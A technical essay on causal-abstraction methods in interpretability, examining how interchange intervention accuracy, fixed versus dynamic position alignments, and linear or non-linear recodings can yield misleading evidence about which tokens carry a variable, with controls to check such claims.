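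## What an interchange intervention tests under fixed and dynamic alignments

The statement "this token carries X" can mean two things. Either the token at index i carries X, or the token with role r carries X, wherever it is. Suppose a researcher has chosen a layer ℓ, a projection P and a set D of prompt pairs. The two claims are then:

- Index i carries X on D if, for every base b and source s in D, copying the P part of h_s(ℓ, i) into h_b(ℓ, i) makes the network output H(b; X ← s), the causal model's prediction.
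- Role r carries X on D if the same holds when we read at L(s) and write at L(b), where L returns the position of the token with role r.

IIA is the share of pairs that satisfy the condition. When the token with role r has index i in every prompt, the same interventions test both claims, so both get the same score. An IIA of 0.9 on prompts like "17+25=" is equally good evidence for "position 3 encodes the carry" and for "the second number encodes the carry". To distinguish the two claims, D must include prompts in which the second number is at another position.

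### A constructed example with four choices

The following network is invented to make every score easy to calculate. All prompts are multiple-choice questions of the same length, with the four choice letters in slots at positions 14, 17, 20 and 23. In the layer under study, the vector at each slot holds only that slot's letter, and the vector at the last token holds the number of the correct slot. A later layer copies the letter from that slot to the last token, and the network outputs it.

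The correct slot is chosen uniformly from the four, independently for the base and the source. The two prompts share no letters. For example, the base has the letters A, B, C and D with answer C, and the source has Q, F, M and T with answer F.

Let the causal model have a single variable, the answer, which it outputs unchanged. Every interchange should then produce the source's answer. A fixed alignment of the answer with position 14 gives these results:

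| Correct slot in the base | Correct slot in the source | Share of pairs | Network's output | Source's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 1/16 | Source's first letter | Yes |
| First | Another | 3/16 | Source's first letter | No |
| Another | Any | 12/16 | Base's answer | No |

The IIA is 1/16 at this position and at each of the other three letter positions. Copying all four letters at once makes the network output the source's letter in the base's correct slot. This is right when the base and source have the same correct slot, which happens in 1/4 of pairs. A dynamic alignment that maps the variable to the correct choice's letter copies F from position 17 in the source over C at position 20 in the base. The network then copies F to the last token, and the IIA is 1.

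The score of 1/16 depends on the pairs chosen as well as the network. If both prompts used A to D in the usual order, copying the first letter would replace A with A. The network would keep the base's answer, which equals the source's answer in a quarter of pairs, so the intervention would score 1/4 despite changing nothing. If the first choice were correct in every prompt, the fixed alignment would score 1.

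### Moving the selection into the causal model

A fixed alignment can also reach 1 on the original pairs if the causal model has more variables. One such model has a variable for each of the four letters and a pointer to the correct slot, and it outputs the letter in the slot that the pointer indicates. The alignment maps the letter variables to positions 14, 17, 20 and 23, and the pointer to the last token.

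Under this causal model, interchanging the first letter at position 14 should change the output to the source's first letter when the base's pointer is 1 and leave it unchanged otherwise. The network does this in every row of the table, so the IIA is now 1. Fifteen sixteenths of the pairs have gone from failures to successes, although the network and the intervention are the same as before. Interchanging the pointer also gives an IIA of 1, because the network and the causal model both output the base's letter in the source's correct slot.

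(The perfect score for the first letter needs a caveat of its own. The causal model predicts no change in three quarters of the pairs, so a site without any influence would score 3/4. A real experiment would need extra pairs in which the base's first choice is correct.)

So the rule that finds the correct letter can be part of the alignment map or part of the causal model. IIA can't distinguish between these options, since both score 1. In the terms of *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under corresponding interventions does not determine where a variable is represented. The alignment specifies that, and here the two alignments describe the same network differently.

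With the dynamic alignment, the causal model has no variable for the choice of slot, so no intervention tests how the network makes that choice. With the fixed alignment, the causal model has a pointer variable, so interventions can test that choice directly, but only for one layout. If the question is six tokens longer, position 14 no longer holds a choice letter, and the fixed alignment gives no sensible prediction.

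A good compromise is to keep the pointer and the four letters in the causal model and use location functions, such as "the letter of the second choice", only for the layout. This tests the selection and still allows the prompts to vary. A causal model with a variable for every token and a pointer that can name any index would also cover every layout, using fixed positions, but it would describe the network's attention almost token by token, and a causal model is meant to be simpler than the network.

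### An answer-based rule has already picked the choice

With the single-variable causal model, the location function must find the correct letter in both prompts before the network runs. We can see how much the intervention's result depends on this choice by reading or writing at other letters in the same pair of prompts.

| Read in the source | Written in the base | Output |
|---|---|---|
| F, the correct letter | Over C, the correct letter | F |
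| Q, a wrong letter | Over C, the correct letter | Q |
| F, the correct letter | Over A, a wrong letter | C |

In the second row, Q transfers as well as the vector at F, so these vectors carry letters, and only the location function marks one of them as the answer. On the source side, the test does not involve the network's own selection.

On the base side, the third row shows that the network takes its output from slot 3 and ignores a change in slot 1, so a perfect score requires the network to use the correct slot. But a perfect score doesn't show where the network works out which slot is correct. Two networks could do this in different layers, one at the color word in the question and the other at the last token, and both would score 1 as long as they copy the letter after the intervention.

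The problem is worse when the read and write rules differ. For example, a network that ignores the question and always repeats the first letter answers only a quarter of the questions correctly. But if we read at the correct letter of the source and write at the first letter of the base, the network outputs the source's answer every time, for an IIA of 1. Reading and writing at the correct letter reduces the IIA to 1/4, because the new letter affects the output only if the base's first choice is correct. Discarding the questions that the network gets wrong would also reveal that it always repeats the first letter, since the first choice would be correct in every remaining prompt.

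A learned selector can similarly perform computation that the network is supposed to perform, so Sun and colleagues had to withhold the question from HyperDAS.

### If the recoding can be any function

In these examples, a location function supplied information that the network should have supplied. The same worry applies to the features taken from a vector. DAS only rotates the vector before swapping coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the recoding can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

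1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of computation, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The abstraction holds for interventions whose values come from actual inputs, as they do in interchange interventions. Roughly, the second condition lets a recoding identify the input from the activations and represent whatever the algorithm would compute for it. The third ensures that some activations produce the output predicted after a swap, and the inverse of the recoding can be built to return them. Perfect IIA can then be achieved for every algorithm, so it is not evidence for any of them.

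The theorem guarantees only that such recodings exist, so the experiments tested whether training can find them. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of short vectors and has to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. With linear recodings, IIA for an algorithm that computes the two comparisons separately fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear recodings, it was nearly optimal in every layer, so the apparent loss of the variables depended on the type of recoding. Even in a network with random weights, the most flexible recoding achieved an IIA above 80%.

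The second task used sentences with a repeated name and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn this task. The algorithm's one variable records whether the sentence has the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Non-linear recodings aligned this variable perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer recoding reached nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training. The IIA of linear recodings roughly followed the model's accuracy during training.

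However, IIA was low when the test sentences contained names not seen in training. The flexible recodings had apparently learned something about the particular names rather than a general way to read and change the sentence pattern.

### How far the argument applies to positions

The theorem is about activations, not token positions, but part of the argument also applies to location functions. In a dynamic alignment, P is linear but the alignment as a whole is not, because it first moves the vector at L(x) to a standard slot, and this rearrangement depends on the prompt. Sutter and colleagues' concern may therefore still apply when a researcher uses only rotations, since the location function adds flexibility that the rotation lacks.

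The causal mask is one of three reasons this flexibility is much more limited than that of an arbitrary recoding. The theorem requires different inputs to have different activations, which may be true of a whole layer but is often false of a single token. For example, no recoding of the vector at "17" in "17+25=" can show the carry, because the mask prevents that vector from depending on "25".

A prompt also has a limited number of tokens. For a given layer and projection, a base with 27 tokens and a source with 33 allow 27 × 33 = 891 single-token copies. If none of these gives the predicted output, no location function can make the intervention succeed.

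The third reason is that a location function assigns each prompt one position, which is used in every pair that includes that prompt. With 100 prompts, there are 100 choices, and these must work for 9,900 ordered pairs of different prompts. Choosing positions separately for each pair, as HyperDAS does, allows up to 9,900 choices for the same 9,900 tests, which makes overfitting much easier.

But a location function can undermine the test even if it conveys very little information. Selecting one of four tokens can convey two bits, enough to identify the correct choice among four, and selecting one of two can convey one bit, enough for a carry. Limits on the size of the rule therefore don't help much for small variables. What the rule depends on matters more, because a rule that uses only the layout has no access to the variable's value.

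### Replies to the triviality argument

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information. If there is reason to think a feature is linear, they suggest restricting the recoding to linear functions.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply differently in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some recoding makes the algorithm an abstraction of it, even if every network that meets the conditions then implements every algorithm for its task. Such a recoding does give control over the network, but they argue that a good explanation must do more, because we usually want to know what a system will do on untested inputs or after further training.

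One of their examples is a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. A general method should also work for shapes and arrows, so if the child fails with arrows, the earlier success did not reveal a general competence. They expect an alignment to generalise in this way only if it uses parts that play a role in how the system works. In support, they cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear methods helped predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task.

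I find this reply convincing for location functions that depend on layout.

The rule "the last token of the second number" gives a position for wordings that nobody has tried, so an experiment on a new wording can prove it wrong. A table that lists a position for each prompt makes no such prediction. An answer-based rule is in between, because it gives a position for any new question with a known answer but can't predict the network's mistakes. On questions the network gets wrong, the rule selects a letter that the network does not use.

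### Spurious features under linear maps

Restricting the recoding to linear functions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes alignments that link two unrelated directions in a vector. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and intervening along the other changes the output. DAS can use the difference between base and source along the first direction to move the vector along the second.

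A small calculation shows how. Suppose one coordinate of a vector records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the network never uses it to choose a verb. Another coordinate controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive ones for "are". Both subjects are singular and have −0.5 there. Now let P project onto the diagonal between the two axes:

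- The base is (−1, −0.5) and the source is (1, −0.5), so the difference is (2, 0).
- Projecting the difference onto the diagonal gives (1, 1).
- The new vector is (0, 0.5), and the verb changes to "are".

The intervention fits a causal model in which women take plural verbs, but the network does not work that way. In this example, a rotation can transfer at most half of the difference from the first coordinate to the second, while a more general linear map can stretch that difference as far as necessary. *Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two classes of input are compact and far enough apart along the separating direction, compared with the distance to the point where the output changes. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

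The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this made the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Llama-3.1 8B, it produced a carry at the last token, where ordinary rotations had failed. In a plot of the two coordinates for layer 20, the prompts were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed by 10 along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

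Removing the two coordinates for the carry reduced Llama's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This doesn't prove that Llama never uses the carry coordinates, since the network may compensate when they are removed. But the same method could also make the carry control the addition of numbers other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying. Together, these results are good evidence that the alignment is spurious, though Llama might still encode a carry non-linearly.

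The carry appeared at a token position that the causal mask allows and that researchers routinely test, so a plausible position and a high IIA are not enough to show that the network uses the variable there.

### When a learned part has more effect than the whole vector

The training objective can also make a token look more important than it is. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole vector at the same site. Copying the whole vector involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone.

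To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose the source differs from the base by (3, −2) in two coordinates, and each unit increase in either coordinate raises the log odds of the source's answer by 1. Copying the whole vector raises the log odds by 3 − 2 = 1, while copying only the first coordinate raises them by 3 because it leaves out the second, which would lower them by 2. The larger effect doesn't mean that the first coordinate isolates the variable better than the whole vector does.

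DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so it favours such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using the last layer's final vector, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. Copying only along the learned direction had 3.0 times that effect. Across six small models, the figure ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt, the result came close to that effect in fourteen models, so most of the excess came from the original objective.

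DAS had a larger effect than whole-vector copying at most sites inside the network. At some of these sites, copying the whole vector had no significant effect, and the learned direction worked mostly by changing what later layers attend to. A map of DAS scores by token can therefore highlight tokens that the network doesn't normally use to carry the information. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute DAS's lead over whole-vector copying on CausalGym to this extra effect.

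Copying the whole vector at one token can also have no effect because another token holds a second copy of the variable, as in the belief-tracking experiments. Tanyel and Ayvaz account for this by measuring both the effect of copying a token alone and the effect it adds when copied together with one other region of the same layer. They use the larger effect as the reference.

Comparing DAS with whole-vector copying is most useful when the causal model predicts the source's own answer. For an ordering variable, the causal model can predict a different letter, so DAS should score higher than whole-vector copying, and the higher score is not a sign of inflation. Inflation can also go undetected with IIA, which records only whether each prediction is correct, not how far the intervention moved the output.

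### Sorting prompts by whether the alignment holds

An average IIA also doesn't show which prompts an alignment fits. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) connect two prompts if interchanges in both directions give the predicted output. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. This extends Geiger and colleagues' 2021 study of BERT, which looked for the largest fully connected group. Li and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which group a new prompt belongs to.

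In the constructed four-choice example, the fixed alignment at position 14 connects two prompts only if the first choice is correct in both. These prompts make up a quarter of the data and have an IIA of 1 among themselves, while the rest have no connections. A researcher comparing the two groups would soon notice that the description omitted the correct slot. Four fixed alignments, one for each slot, would cover every prompt but only a quarter of the pairs. The remaining pairs, in which the correct slots differ, test whether the network encodes a letter the same way in different slots, which only a dynamic alignment implies.

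Li and colleagues found a similar explanation for a middling score in GPT-2 small, which they had trained to evaluate the expression (o₁ and o₂) or o₃. Aligning the final result with position 77 in layer 7 gave an IIA of about 0.78. The alignment worked mostly on prompts where "o₁ and o₂" was false, so that the result equaled o₃. A separate search located o₃ itself at that position and layer. The score was thus a sign that the token carried o₃ rather than the final result.

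In another experiment, Gemma-2 2B read ten short descriptions such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the last token encodes that description's place in the list. Sorting showed that this mostly held for the first three descriptions and the last, but not for the six in between. IIA was 90% on prompts selected by a classifier that used only the place in the list, and 98% on prompts selected by a classifier that used features of the model's activations.

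High scores within a group can be misleading, though. For the language spoken in a city, Llama-3.1 8B had an overall IIA of 14.3%, but IIA was about 98% within groups of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities. When both cities in a pair have the same language, the causal model predicts no change, so an intervention with no effect counts as a success. Li and colleagues rightly treat these groups as a sign that the subspace fails to represent language in general.

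Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, let the causal model depend on the input. They assign each prompt a model either with or without intermediate variables. The model without intermediate variables is always faithful but explains nothing. They measure a hypothesis's strength by how many prompts get a model with intermediate variables, and its faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In the four-choice example, applying the fixed alignment only to prompts whose first choice is correct gives a faithfulness of 1 and covers a quarter of the prompts.

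In a test of this idea, GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers. The model kept the numbers separate up to layer 4 and had the full sum by layer 11. In between, partial sums had intermediate scores, which suggested that the model was at different stages for different inputs. Combining causal models explained more prompts at every level of faithfulness. Each variable's subspace could draw on the vectors of all six tokens together, so the method did not require choosing a position, but the alignment cannot show which token carries a partial sum.

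### Controls for a claim about position

The following controls distinguish between the explanations above, with the carry as the example and "the last token of the second number" as the role.

1. **Shift the text.** Add a neutral prefix to both prompts, then to the source only, then to the base only. Run each intervention at the role's new position and at the old index. If the role carries the variable, only the new position should work. Wu and colleagues' prefix test on Alpaca covered part of this. A score that holds when both prompts shift but falls when only one does suggests that the vector also carries positional information.
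2. **Hold out whole layouts.** Train the subspace, and any learned location function, on some wordings of the sum and test them on others. Hold out numbers or names as well, because the flexible recodings for repeated names failed on new names.
3. **Apply the rule to a wrong role.** Train DAS again with the same settings at the last token of the first number, which cannot contain the carry. Any score above that of a random subspace must come from something else, such as a correlation between the first number and the carry. For an answer-based rule, read the letter of a wrong choice in the source and check whether it transfers equally well.
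4. **Repeat the search in an untrained network.** Use the same architecture with random weights, and include the search for positions. A high score means that the method can produce the result without a trained mechanism. A low score is less conclusive, because the directions behind a parasite feature may only exist after training.
5. **Copy the whole vector and remove the subspace.** The first test shows what the network itself transmits from the token. The second shows whether the network needs the subspace for ordinary answers, though other parts may compensate for its loss.

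Position errors and feature errors need separate scores. For a sample of prompts, mark the correct token by hand and compare it with the output of the location function. Let q be the share of pairs in which both positions are right, a the IIA on those pairs, and c the IIA on the others. Then

IIA = q · a + (1 − q) · c

With q = 0.8, a = 0.95 and c = 0.1, the IIA is 0.78. An alignment that always finds the right token but has a = 0.78 has the same IIA. The first needs a better location function, and the second needs a different subspace, layer or causal model. On the CausalGym tasks affected by the swapped positions, q would have been at most 0.88 and in some cases 0, so measuring it would have revealed the error before anyone trained a subspace.

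If q is low, researchers can rerun the failed pairs at the hand-marked tokens with the same subspace. Any pairs that now succeed had failed because of the token position. If many still fail, the next step is to train a new subspace at the marked tokens and test it on held-out pairs. An improvement suggests that the features were the problem. If the score stays low, the remaining possible causes are the layer, the causal model and the assumption that a single token carries the variable.
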